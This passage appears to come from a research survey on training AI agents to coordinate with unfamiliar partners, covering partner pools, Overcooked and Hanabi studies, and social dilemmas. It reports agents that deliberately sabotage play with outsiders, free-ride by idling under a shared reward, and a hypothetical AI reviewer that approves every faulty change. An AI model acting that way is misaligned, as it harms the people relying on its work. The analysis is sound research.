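Two copies of one policy do worse than J* because they have no way to decide in advance who takes which object. If each takes object 1 with probability p, they choose different objects with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. Over ten rounds, they can choose at random until they pick different objects and then repeat those choices, which earns about 9.0 points on average. Two partners with rigid habits are therefore slightly easier to work with here than a copy that is also adapting.

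In practice, training can come very close to such a ceiling. In Sriraman and colleagues' game with eight equally good actions and 20 rounds, the first guess matches one time in eight, and an agent can copy its partner for the other 19 rounds. The ceiling is (1/8 + 19)/20, or 95.6%. Agents from four of the nine training set-ups they compared scored between 95.2% and 95.6%. Three of the other set-ups produced agents that stayed below 70%, so training did not always find a best response to the pool, even though a simple one existed.

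### A pool of good partners

Even if all the partners are good, the pool average isn't necessarily equivalent to the task, because good partners remove only the shortfall. Regret alone can still reduce the reward to half the optimum, as in the two-object task.

In Hanabi too, and on a larger scale, the partners' skill did not guarantee a high average. The twelve agents averaged 23.97 with their own copies but only 2.52 in cross-play. Their average shortfall was therefore at most 25 − 23.97 = 1.03 points, while their average regret with one another was at least 23.97 − 2.52 = 21.45. They had never practised together, so an agent trained with all twelve might well have done better.

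An agent that does well with good partners in training may still do badly with others that are just as good. Sriraman and colleagues built Task-Relay, a task in which two agents use tools to make an object and can choose among five ways of making it. Agents trained by two methods for generating varied pools scored 74% and 79% with partners that each knew one way, but 8% and 18% with partners that could switch between several ways and were, if anything, more capable. Each side kept waiting for the other to commit. However, an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method scored 90% with the rigid partners and 83% with the flexible ones.

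Making the training partners more cooperative can raise the training score without improving the agent. Wang and colleagues generate partners with an adjustable incentive to be competent. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, strengthening this incentive raised the agent's return with its training partners, but its return with unfamiliar partners peaked at an intermediate setting. In a food-gathering game, both returns rose with the incentive, so the effect depends on the task.

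### When idling scores as well as helping

A pool of very good partners creates another problem if every partner can reach J* without help. An agent that does nothing then earns J* with all of them, has zero regret and is a best response to the pool. An agent that does half the work also earns J*, so training on the average reward doesn't favor it over the idle agent. If effort reduces reward even slightly, the idle agent scores higher.

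The argument holds only if the partners can reach the optimum without help. If two cooks have 400 steps to deliver as many soups as possible, a second working cook normally adds soups, so idling lowers the score. Idling is more likely to tie with helping when one cook can reach the maximum score alone, such as when there is a single order and plenty of time.

Rewarding the agent only for what it adds, J(π, πⱼ) − J(idle, πⱼ), where "idle" is a policy that does nothing, would not break the tie. The subtracted term is the same for every policy π, so it leaves their ranking unchanged. The difference is still useful in testing, where it would reveal an agent that has been relying on its partners to earn the reward.

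Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured how closely reward tracks cooperation in Overcooked. They counted how often one cook's action enabled a useful action by the other, as when one leaves an onion on the counter and the other puts it in a soup. They paired agents from four pool-based training methods with 36 people. The correlation between reward and the number of these handovers was 0.81 in the Forced Coordination layout but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where one cook can do everything. In self-play in Counter Circuit, two of the agents both earned 120 points, one with about ten useful handovers and the other with about two.

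Few handovers can mean that an agent is idling, but they can also mean that each cook is making their own soup. Other results from the same study are more worrying. People in Counter Circuit often started a handover, but the agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of them, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination. When Biswas and colleagues replaced the person with a script that only passed onions across the counter, two of the four agents ignored every onion and their teams delivered no soup. Adding a bonus for useful handovers during training increased them and left the task reward about the same, which suggests that cooperative and uncooperative ways of playing had earned nearly the same original reward.

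Language-model teams show related patterns. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) scores coordination separately from the rest of the task. Teams of different models coordinated worse than teams of copies of one model in every case, yet mostly earned more on the basic tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under a shared reward as a recurring failure in the field. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines a system in which one agent plans the reasoning and another carries it out. After training, the second agent often wrote nothing and left the work to the planner. This led to wrong answers, which lowered the reward, so a tie between the rewards for working and not working cannot fully explain the behavior.

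### When each agent has its own reward

In a mixed-motive game, a policy that maximises the focal agent's average reward can reduce the group's welfare, and vice versa. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, defecting on a cooperator benefits the defector but lowers the pair's total reward.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, study a larger case. Six players hold 40 units each and may pay 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with probability p. With p = 0.4, the expected results for two kinds of partner are:

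| The five partners | Focal agent pays | Focal agent keeps | Group keeps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays 20 in all | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Each pays 20 in all | 0 | 24 | 84 |
| Each pays 40 in all | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Each pays 40 in all | 0 | 40 | 40 |

With partners who pay an equal share of the target, the focal agent gains 4 units by paying nothing, and the group loses 36. With partners who pay everything they have, the fund reaches its target without the focal agent, so anything the agent pays is wasted. An agent trained to maximise its own average payoff against either kind of partner would learn to pay nothing.

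Huynh and colleagues tested five existing language models with these partners rather than training agents on them, and none of the models consistently played the best response. Alongside the most generous partners, the best response was to pay zero, but the models paid between 4.5 units (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 32.9 (Grok 4.20) on average. Self-play results poorly predicted how the models would do in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Qwen agent usually skipped its last payment, and the others had paid nothing extra to make up for it.

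The identity for the pool average still holds in such games if J* is the most the focal agent itself could earn, but its meaning changes. In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma that maximum is 15, which an agent can earn only by defecting every round against a partner that keeps cooperating. Of always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, only always-cooperate has zero shortfall, so the partner the agent can exploit most is the one that counts as fully competent.

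A researcher who cares about the group therefore has to measure the other players' returns as well. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the focal players' average return as its main score and proposes the background players' return as a secondary one, since it may indicate how an agent would affect people. The sum of everyone's returns would not work as a main score across the whole suite, because it is always zero in a zero-sum game. In the first version of the suite, Leibo and colleagues found that background players earned more on average alongside agents trained to maximise the rewards of others. In one game based on Chicken, where each of two players does best by standing firm while the other gives way, these agents raised the background players' returns a great deal but made them slightly less equal.

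## What makes a partner cooperative

The word "cooperative" can describe a partner's reward, its ability or its behaviour, and a partner can be cooperative in one of these respects but not the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a focal agent earns most with a partner that never retaliates against defection. In a shared cooking task, it earns most with a partner that cooks well. People call both partners cooperative, the first for its behaviour and the second for its ability.

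### Shared and mixed rewards

In any shared-goal task, the partner has the same reward function as the focal agent, so it gains exactly what the focal agent gains. Sharing a reward function doesn't determine how the partner acts, since an untrained cook wandering at random has the same reward function as an expert.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) allows teammates to have goals of their own as long as these don't conflict with the common task. Its example is a soccer match among strangers whose contracts pay forwards for goals and midfielders for assists.

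A prosocial partner's reward mixes its own payoff with other players' payoffs. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define it for two players i and j as

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ.

A player with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 weighs both payoffs equally, and one with α = 1 is selfless. Villin and colleagues train their background cooks on a different mixture, λ times the cook's own reward plus (1 − λ) times the sum of everyone's rewards. With two players, this equals Rᵢ + (1 − λ)Rⱼ, which gives the same preferences as α = (1 − λ)/(2 − λ). As λ falls from 1 to 0, α rises only from 0 to 0.5, so the mixture never gives the other cook's reward more weight than the cook's own.

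That limit is sensible. A prosocial player gives up c points to give its partner b points whenever αb > (1 − α)c. At α = 0.5, it does so only if b exceeds c, so the players' combined score rises. A selfless player (α = 1) would give up 10 points to give its partner 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that values of α near 1 can be bad for both the agent and the group.

A prosocial partner's behavior depends on the game. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 4 to the partner and defecting is worth 5(1 − α). Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5α and defecting is worth 1. When α exceeds 0.2, cooperating is worth more in both cases, so the partner cooperates unconditionally.

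In the Stag Hunt, a prosocial player will still forage if it expects the other player to. Suppose two players who hunt together earn 2 each, a player who forages earns 1 whatever the other does, and a lone hunter loses 2. A selfish player should hunt only if it thinks the other is at least 75% likely to hunt. For a player with α = 0.5, the threshold is 37.5%. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making even one of the players more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt.

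### Competence

A competent partner is one with whom some policy can earn at least a threshold return K:

max over π of J(π, πⱼ) ≥ K.

Wang and colleagues use this test. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) uses an older version, in which an agent is competent if, for every task, some team from the pool that includes it reaches a minimum score. A skilled cook that no agent in the pool can work with fails the older test but passes the newer one, which allows any conceivable policy as a partner.

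Neither test depends on what the partner wants or knows. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which two agents take turns at slot machines and the goal is to maximise their combined winnings. One agent knows how well each machine pays. The other doesn't know that it is on a team, can't use the best machine, and plays whichever of the others has paid best so far. The informed agent may raise the combined winnings by passing up the best machine for a turn to show its partner how another one pays. The partner contributes to the team without intending to.

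### Three patterns of behaviour

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) describes simple strategies for the repeated dilemma by five probabilities of cooperating. The first is for the opening round, and the other four apply after rounds in which both players cooperated, only this player did, only the other did, or neither did, in that order. The unconditional cooperator is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and tit-for-tat, the standard reciprocator, is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0).

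They also strictly define a reciprocating strategy, using long-run average payoffs. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, which is 4 in the earlier table. Two copies of the strategy must average R each, and if the other player's defections push the strategy's average below R, that player must also average less than R. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls a closely related class of strategies "good". Always-cooperate meets the first condition but not the second, because always-defect averages 5 against it.

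The definition leaves out two practical problems. First, in a three-round game, a player can gain a point by defecting against tit-for-tat in the last round, though one point is negligible in a long-run average. Second, players can make mistakes. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that occasional mistakes can trap two tit-for-tat players in retaliation until they do no better than two players choosing at random, who would average 2.5 with these payoffs. Strategies that sometimes forgive a defection avoid this.

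A compliant partner acts as if every message it receives is true and carries out every request it can. In the two-lever game, a focal agent that announces "left" always scores with such a partner, even without a convention. Compliance differs from unconditional cooperation because a compliant partner will defect if asked to. Compliance matters most for language-model agents, which can make reports and requests in ordinary language. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests how well such agents adapt to one another without an agreed protocol.

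### Competent partners that fail

The robot chef that halts when anyone comes too close passes the competence test at the start of the episode, but once it has blocked the kitchen, nobody can finish a dish. To rule out this behavior, Wang and colleagues also require per-state competence, which means that from every state the focal agent encounters, some partner must still be able to reach a threshold return.

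A partner that sticks to its own convention can pass both tests. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes a hypothetical cook that has learned to expect onions from the right and may not react properly when a person brings them from the left. The cook and the person share a goal, and anyone who switches to the cook's convention can still do well.

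Researchers disagree about whether such partners belong in a training pool. Wang and colleagues want competent partners with whom the focal agent does badly, because a low return indicates a convention it hasn't learned. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, look for "reasonable" teammates and try to exclude arbitrary conventions, because even another run of the same algorithm is unlikely to arrive at them. The better choice depends on whom the agent will meet. Practising a convention found in only one training run is mostly wasted, but people also follow arbitrary conventions, and an agent that works with people has to follow them too.

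### Sabotage

Some partners only appear to insist on a convention. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook that begins by putting a plate in an odd place. If the other cook picks it up, the two work normally. If not, the first cook ruins the game. They call this signal a handshake. Handshakes can develop when training rewards agents for doing well with their own team and badly with other teams. After a failed handshake, switching to the cook's convention no longer helps.

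Cui and colleagues treat sabotage as behaviour: an agent recognises an unfamiliar partner and deliberately plays badly, for instance by playing unplayable cards in Hanabi. Wang and colleagues define it as a property of the training objective. An objective encourages sabotage if a partner can raise its own training score by becoming incompetent in states it reaches with the focal agent, which lowers the return that anyone could earn from those states. They explain why with the robot chef, which might halt as a side effect of training that puts safety first, or because halting increases the focal agent's regret and training rewards that. Only the second objective encourages sabotage, even though the behaviour is the same in both cases.

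Partners trained only to maximise the focal agent's regret can have a strong incentive to sabotage the team. Wang and colleagues built a five-step game in which one action loses the team a point and ends the game. Partners trained this way chose that action with near certainty in over a third of the 341 possible states. When the objective also rewarded competence in each state, the probability fell close to zero.

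*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) instead defines self-sabotage as behaviour that goes against an agent's own interest in the underlying game because the agent's training objective rewards something else. To rule it out, the paper requires each partner to be rational, meaning that its policy is a best response to at least one policy the other player might follow.

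They illustrate this with a small game much like the two-lever game, except that the partner has a third lever that takes a point from both players whatever the focal agent does. A partner trained to minimise the focal agent's return will always pull this lever, and the focal agent learns nothing useful because no reply helps. A rational partner never pulls the third lever, but it can still pull the lever that the focal agent neglects. The focal agent can respond by pulling each of its two levers half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5.

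The two definitions can classify the same partner differently. The robot chef may well be a best response to a partner who keeps clear, and would then count as rational even though it halts for everyone else. A slightly slow cook may be competent in every state without being a best response to anyone. The per-state test seems better suited to long tasks, in which a learning agent often strays into states that an ideal partner would avoid. However, it requires someone to choose a threshold, which the rationality test does not.

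### Why the field assumes good faith

Both definitions come from research related to ad hoc teamwork, the study of agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. Stone and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of strangers in a foreign park helping an injured cyclist. They may share no language, and nobody knows who has a phone or medical training, but they all have the same goal.

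The proposed evaluation rests on a similar assumption. A researcher draws a team that reaches the minimum score, removes one member at random and puts the agent under test in its place. The researcher repeats this with many teams and tasks, and compares two agents by the total scores of the teams they joined. Since every team was good before the change, a low score is some evidence about the newcomer. If the pool included saboteurs, a low score might reflect their behavior more than the newcomer's.

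Mirsky and colleagues define ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over teammates, and collaborative teammates. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the same three. A partner that works against the task therefore falls outside the problem. Wang and colleagues add a practical reason for leaving such partners out of training. If the return is low whatever the focal agent does, the agent learns little about coordination.

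Assuming that partners are cooperative is a reasonable way to study coordination separately from trust. But an agent that meets strangers after deployment often cannot check whether they are cooperative, and results that rely on this assumption don't show how the agent would perform if they weren't.

### Cooperation and social welfare

A partner can act in good faith towards a task but not towards the people it affects. A company might use one AI agent to write code and another to review it, and reward both whenever the reviewer approves a change. A reviewer that approves everything would have the same reward as the writer, be fully competent by the writer's measure and comply with every request, but the company would get faulty code. Making the reviewer prosocial wouldn't help if it counted only the two agents' payoffs.

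*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a 2023 contest based on Melting Pot, defines cooperative intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals while also raising social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of other agents. It measures social welfare as the sum of all players' returns. The approving reviewer is not cooperative by this definition if the company is one of the players.

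The contest scored only the focal agents' average return, which was narrower than its definition of cooperation. It accounted for welfare only by using scenarios in which agents could do well for themselves while promoting it. Teams with high scores often left the background players with low returns. In one recorded episode, two focal agents cooperated at the expense of the only background agent, killing it and then sharing the territory.

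The three-round Prisoner's Dilemma shows how score and welfare can diverge. Suppose each strategy below meets always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat equally often:

| Focal agent plays | Its own average return | Average total for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 8.00 | 21 |
| Always-defect | 8.33 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 8.67 | 19 |
| Best response to the pool | 9.33 | 17 |

The best response to the pool would win a contest scored on own return, although always-cooperate produces the most welfare. Always-cooperate is still a poor example of cooperative intelligence, because it earns nothing against always-defect. Tit-for-tat comes second in both columns and fits the definition best, at least in this game.

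None of the other kinds of partner automatically satisfies the definition. A partner with the same reward promotes welfare whenever it succeeds, but it may succeed only with agents that know its convention. A competent partner needs to work well with only one policy, and a compliant partner can do good or harm depending on what it is asked to do. Whether a prosocial partner satisfies the definition depends on what counts as "its goals". With α = 0.5, it maximises its mixed reward by cooperating even with always-defect, but its own payoff is then zero.

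The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the formal definition of a cooperative agent as an open research question. It also expects most people to choose an assistant that protects their interests over one that always puts the common good first. That preference favours reciprocators over unconditional cooperators.

As training partners, the six kinds give the focal agent different things to learn:

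| Partner | What the focal agent has a chance to learn |
|---|---|
| Same reward | Which of its actions help the team, including those that pay off only through the partner's work |
| Competent | At least one good way of doing the task with someone else |
| Prosocial | That risky cooperation can pay, as in the Stag Hunt |
| Unconditional cooperator | What mutual cooperation earns, and that defecting earns more |
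| Reciprocator | That defecting costs future cooperation, if it defects often enough in training to meet retaliation |
| Compliant | Which reports and requests get useful results, whether or not the reports are true |

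## How the pool shapes behaviour when the goal is shared

The smallest training pool contains only a copy of the focal agent. In shared-goal tasks, training with this pool produces poor teammates, and researchers have built larger pools mainly to fix that problem.

### Why self-play fails with strangers

In the zero-sum version of the two-lever game, an agent that pulls each lever half the time earns an average of 0 against any opponent. An agent that pulls left 60% of the time loses that guarantee, because an opponent who wins when the levers differ can pull right every time and gain an average of 0.2 points a round. In self-play the opponent is a copy that also learns, so it soon exploits any such habit, and training tends towards an even split. This is the minimax policy, the one with the highest guaranteed return, so a stranger's mistakes cannot push the agent's average below 0.

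In the shared-goal version, p = 0.5 also gives the same average with every partner, 0.5 points. But self-play moves the agent away from it, because two copies match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises in both directions. A run that starts at 0.51 moves towards 1, and a run that starts at 0.49 moves towards 0. Training doubles the agent's self-play return from 0.5 to 1 but reduces its worst-case return from 0.5 to 0, which is what it earns with an agent from a run that went the other way.

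Training several agents together does little to help. Each agent gets more reward by adapting to the others, so they tend to end up playing alike, as Strouse and colleagues point out.

### The 2019 Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues showed in 2019 how much this matters with people. They compared agents trained by self-play, agents from a small population that trained together, and agents trained with a behaviour clone of human players. They first paired each agent with a second clone, built from separate recordings. The self-play and population agents scored far lower with this clone than with their usual partners. The clone's weaknesses explain only part of the drop, because an agent trained directly with the test clone did much better. Much of the drop was therefore regret rather than shortfall, as defined earlier.

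They then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with a clone scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two types in the remaining two. Across all kitchens, they scored statistically significantly higher than agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) or population training (p < 0.01). The researchers had removed 41 games, and in many of these people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With all 41 included, the lead over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06).

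The self-play agents' failures looked like private conventions. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the other one. In Coordination Ring, they usually stuck to one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller with people than with the clone.

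Carroll and colleagues also considered that practising with a clone might help whether or not the clone resembles a person, because clones act more randomly than trained agents and so expose the agent to more of the kitchen's possible states. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, and later work has made it more plausible.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Two years later, Strouse and colleagues obtained good teammates without any human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts with the pool described earlier, which contains 32 self-play agents trained from different seeds. Three checkpoints of each agent make 96 partners, ranging from beginners to experts. Agents from different seeds learn different conventions, so when two cooks meet head-on, agents from some runs will step left and agents from others will step right. The researchers then freeze all the partners and train a new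 agent as a best response to the whole pool. Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

To find out which kind of variety mattered, the researchers removed the early checkpoints from some pools and varied the partners' neural networks in others. This table gives the average number of soups per episode with three groups of held-out partners:

| Training pool | Human clone | Other self-play agents | Untrained agents |
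|---|---|---|---|
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Finished agents and checkpoints | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished agents and checkpoints, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Adding checkpoints to the pool more than doubled the number of soups the agent made with the human clone. It also greatly improved results with untrained partners, but that gain is less impressive because the pool with checkpoints contains untrained agents. Varying the partners' networks helped only when there were no checkpoints. All four pools contained 32 seeds, so evidently different conventions alone were not enough to produce a good teammate, and much of the improvement came from practice with less skilled partners.

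In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups on average (p < 0.001 in every comparison), and people preferred these agents to all the others. These agents also moved more than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that they got stuck less often. One of the other methods trained agents with a human clone, as in the 2019 study, but that clone came from half of only five recorded games per kitchen. The result therefore shows that training with a varied pool can beat training with a weak model of people. Agents trained with a better model might have performed better.

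### Building diversity into a pool

Random seeds leave variety to chance, and sometimes the runs all turn out alike. When *PopGen* applied Fictitious Co-Play to its own version of Overcooked, almost every partner in the pool specialised in fetching onions. The focal agent therefore had little reason to learn that job, and with held-out partners it never put an onion in a pot. Researchers have tried to prevent this in three ways.

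One way is to reward partners for acting differently from each other. Sarkar and colleagues describe a method that adds a penalty to training, namely the average, over states s and pairs of partners, of

exp(−D(π₁(s), π₂(s))).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they become more different. Identical partners get a penalty of 1. Two lever-pullers, one choosing left 90% of the time and the other 10%, get a penalty of 0.17. Other methods compare whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in an episode.

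These measures ignore the task's reward. Two cooks who carry onions along different routes count as diverse, even if a teammate could respond to both in the same way. The choice between action-based and trajectory-based measures may not matter much. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) replaced the first kind with the second and got similar scores.

Another approach looks for teams that work well internally but badly with each other. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) sets out the common principle, which is to maximise each partner's self-play return while minimising its cross-play return with the rest of the pool. In its simplest form, partner i maximises

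J(πᵢ, πᵢ) − λ Σ_{j≠i} J(πᵢ, πⱼ),

where λ sets how strongly training favours incompatibility. If the pool already contains a left-puller and λ is 1, a second left-puller scores 1 − 1 = 0 and a right-puller scores 1 − 0 = 1. A cook that merely takes another route gains nothing, because it still works well with the others.

Training all the partners at once can be unstable. Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, instead trains them one at a time and freezes the earlier ones. The objective also rewards partners for deliberately failing with outsiders, which is the handshake problem described earlier.

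### Partners written from descriptions

*PopGen* takes a third approach and defines diversity in words. A language model writes many descriptions of how someone might play, such as a cook who only moves onions to the pot, and picks the most realistic, relevant and specific ones. It then turns each description into a short program that plays the game. Another model checks recorded games against the description, and feedback from these games guides the next attempt. The resulting programs matched their descriptions in 66% of games. When the language model instead wrote reward functions to train the partners, they matched in 43% of games, and agents trained with them scored lower in all four test environments than agents trained with the programs.

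The researchers measured a pool's diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of its descriptions. To separate the effect of diversity from that of extra training, they gave every Overcooked pool eight places and filled them with copies of one, two, three, four, six or eight different partners. They generated five pools for each number of partners. Diversity rose from 0 with one partner to 0.51 with four, and then levelled off. With one or two different partners, every focal agent scored about zero with at least one held-out partner. With three or more, the worst-case return rose sharply, to as much as 39 points on average. Adding the fourth partner raised the average return by 34%, but further partners added little, so a few partners with clearly different jobs were enough in this kitchen.

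Agents trained with *PopGen*'s pools had the highest average return in all four environments, although in two of them, including Overcooked, the error bars overlapped with CoMeDi's. Their worst-case return in Overcooked was 31.2 points, compared with 11.2 for CoMeDi and zero for Fictitious Co-Play. The standard deviation of that worst-case return between runs was 44.6, so one training run offers little assurance of a similar result. The test partners were hand-written scripts, which were more like the partners in *PopGen*'s pools than those in the other methods' pools. The experiment is good evidence that a pool should cover the jobs that partners might do, but it did not include people.

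### Partners that can change their convention

A varied pool can still teach an agent to be too accommodating. If each partner sticks to its own single convention, the agent does best by following that convention, even when it is a poor one. Sriraman and colleagues argue that real partners differ in how many conventions they can use. For example, a cook may put plates in an awkward place because it can't use any other convention, or only because nobody has started a better one.

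The ConventionPlay method builds the pool in layers. It trains many rigid agents in self-play and groups them by convention, using their cross-play returns. It then trains more flexible partners, each as a best response to agents from a random subset of the conventions. Each can follow at least two conventions, but not all of them. Finally, the focal agent trains with both rigid and flexible partners.

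The focal agent learns to try a better convention for a while and to give in if its partner doesn't follow. Whether this pays depends on how common flexible partners are. Suppose the partner's current convention earns L points a round, a better one earns H, and there are T rounds. The agent spends k rounds trying the better convention and earns nothing during that time. If the partner can switch with probability q, trying is worthwhile when

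q(H − L)(T − k) > kL.

With L = 0.5, H = 1, T = 20 and k = 4, at least a quarter of partners must be able to switch. In Sriraman and colleagues' 20-round matching game, ConventionPlay agents held out for three to six rounds against a partner committed to the worst convention, while most other agents gave in after one to three rounds.

The next table gives returns as a percentage of the maximum, in versions of three games where every convention has a different payoff. ConventionPlay appears in the version that groups agents by spectral clustering, a standard way of finding groups of similar items. The comparison column gives the best result among seven other training set-ups:

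| Game | Test partners | Best other method | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | Rigid | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Matching actions | Flexible | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Rigid | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Flexible | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | Rigid | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay | Flexible | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The gain is largest in Task-Relay, where the deadlock described earlier held the other agents back. Sriraman and colleagues report a loss of 0–5% with rigid partners, but the loss was larger in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differed in value. There, ConventionPlay scored 74.3% with rigid partners, and the best other method scored 81.3%. A developer who expects mostly rigid partners would therefore do better with an ordinary pool in that task.

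### Recognising a partner's strategy

As a pool becomes more varied, the focal agent has more strategies to recognise and more responses to learn. Training may settle on a compromise that works passably with every partner. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a signalling game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In each of 16 rounds, a sender sees a number from 1 to 4 and uses its own code to choose one of four signals. The receiver can guess the number, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong, or pass and earn 0. The number is then revealed.

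If all codes are equally common, a blind guess loses half a point on average, so a receiver that never learns the code does best by always passing. A receiver with a memory can pass on the first three new signals, work out the fourth by elimination, and score about 13 points. This second policy is far better but much harder to learn. In the experiment, a single best response did about as well as a more adaptive method when the pool was small, but did worse as the pool grew.

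The adaptive method of Ni and colleagues divides the work among specialists. It first measures how similar two teams A and B are by comparing mixed teams with the original ones:

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)].

If the original teams earn 200 and 160 and the two mixed teams earn 90 each, the similarity is 180/360 = 0.5. The method groups similar partners and trains one best response for each group. It also trains one network for each group and one for the whole pool to predict what a partner will do next, such as pick up an onion. During play, it finds the group whose network's predictions most closely match those of the whole-pool network, and uses that group's best response. The researchers describe this as theory of mind, the ability to infer what others intend.

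With a pool of ten partners, the method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. The researchers also varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit and tested with 25 held-out partners. Both methods improved as the pool grew, but the specialists improved more, so a large pool is more useful to an agent that has some way of organising what it learns.

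### TALENTS and the Forced Coordination exception

TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), also allows for partners that change strategy during an episode. It trains a model on recorded games to compress each agent's behaviour into a short list of numbers, then sorts these lists into clusters that represent types of partner. The model can also generate new partners of each type. The focal agent is given its partner's type during training, but in testing it infers the type by comparing each type's predicted actions with what the partner does.

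After each action, the agent updates the weight of every type much as Bayes' rule would. It then adds one step, sharing out a small fraction α of the total weight equally:

new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/K,

where K is the number of types. No type's weight can fall below α/K, so the agent never rules one out completely. Suppose there are two types, and each action is four times as probable under the partner's true type as under the other. If the partner changes type after 20 actions, plain Bayesian updating needs 21 more actions to favour the new type. If the agent also shares out the weight with α = 0.1, two are enough. In the paper's test, the researchers replaced the partner midway through an episode, and a version of TALENTS without the sharing step earned less after the change.

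The researchers compared TALENTS with GAMMA, which also generates partners from a learned model but does not sort them into types, and with a single best response to the original pool. They used harder kitchens with two recipes, time limits and bonuses for fast deliveries. These are the mean scores with 12 held-out partners, after training on a pool of 24 agents with different preferences:

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
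|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS clearly did best in Open and Hallway and matched the single best response in Ring. In Forced Coordination, the single best response did better than both of the more elaborate methods, and it did so again with two other training pools, one of them built as in Fictitious Co-Play. These gaps are not much larger than their standard errors, but they all favour the single best response.

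*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* attributes this to a weak learning signal. Many of the generated partners are unskilled, and in Forced Coordination the focal agent gets no reward with a partner that never contributes. If the reward is zero in every episode, the average gradient is also zero. TALENTS also draws partners more often when the team scores badly with them, so it trains more with the partners it learns least from. This explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers did not test it by removing the unskilled partners.

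In a test of TALENTS with people, each of 119 participants played three four-minute rounds, one with each type of agent, in the Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination kitchen. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher overall than teams with either of the other agents. Participants also rated TALENTS above the single best response for trust and for how smoothly the team worked.

### Limits of diversity

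A more varied pool is not always better, even within Overcooked. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) generated the pool with the most varied behaviour of those they compared, but agents trained with it coordinated worse with new partners. None of several diversity measures predicted well how an agent would coordinate. Pools that helped the agent learn to infer its partner's intentions were more useful.

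Pool size is not a reliable guide either. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) tested several methods with three pool sizes in nine kitchens, and larger pools clearly helped only where there was more than one recipe. This agrees with the levelling-off in *PopGen*. Once a pool covers the main ways of doing a simple task, extra partners mostly repeat them. In a task that can be done in more ways, a pool of the same size may leave out many strategies.

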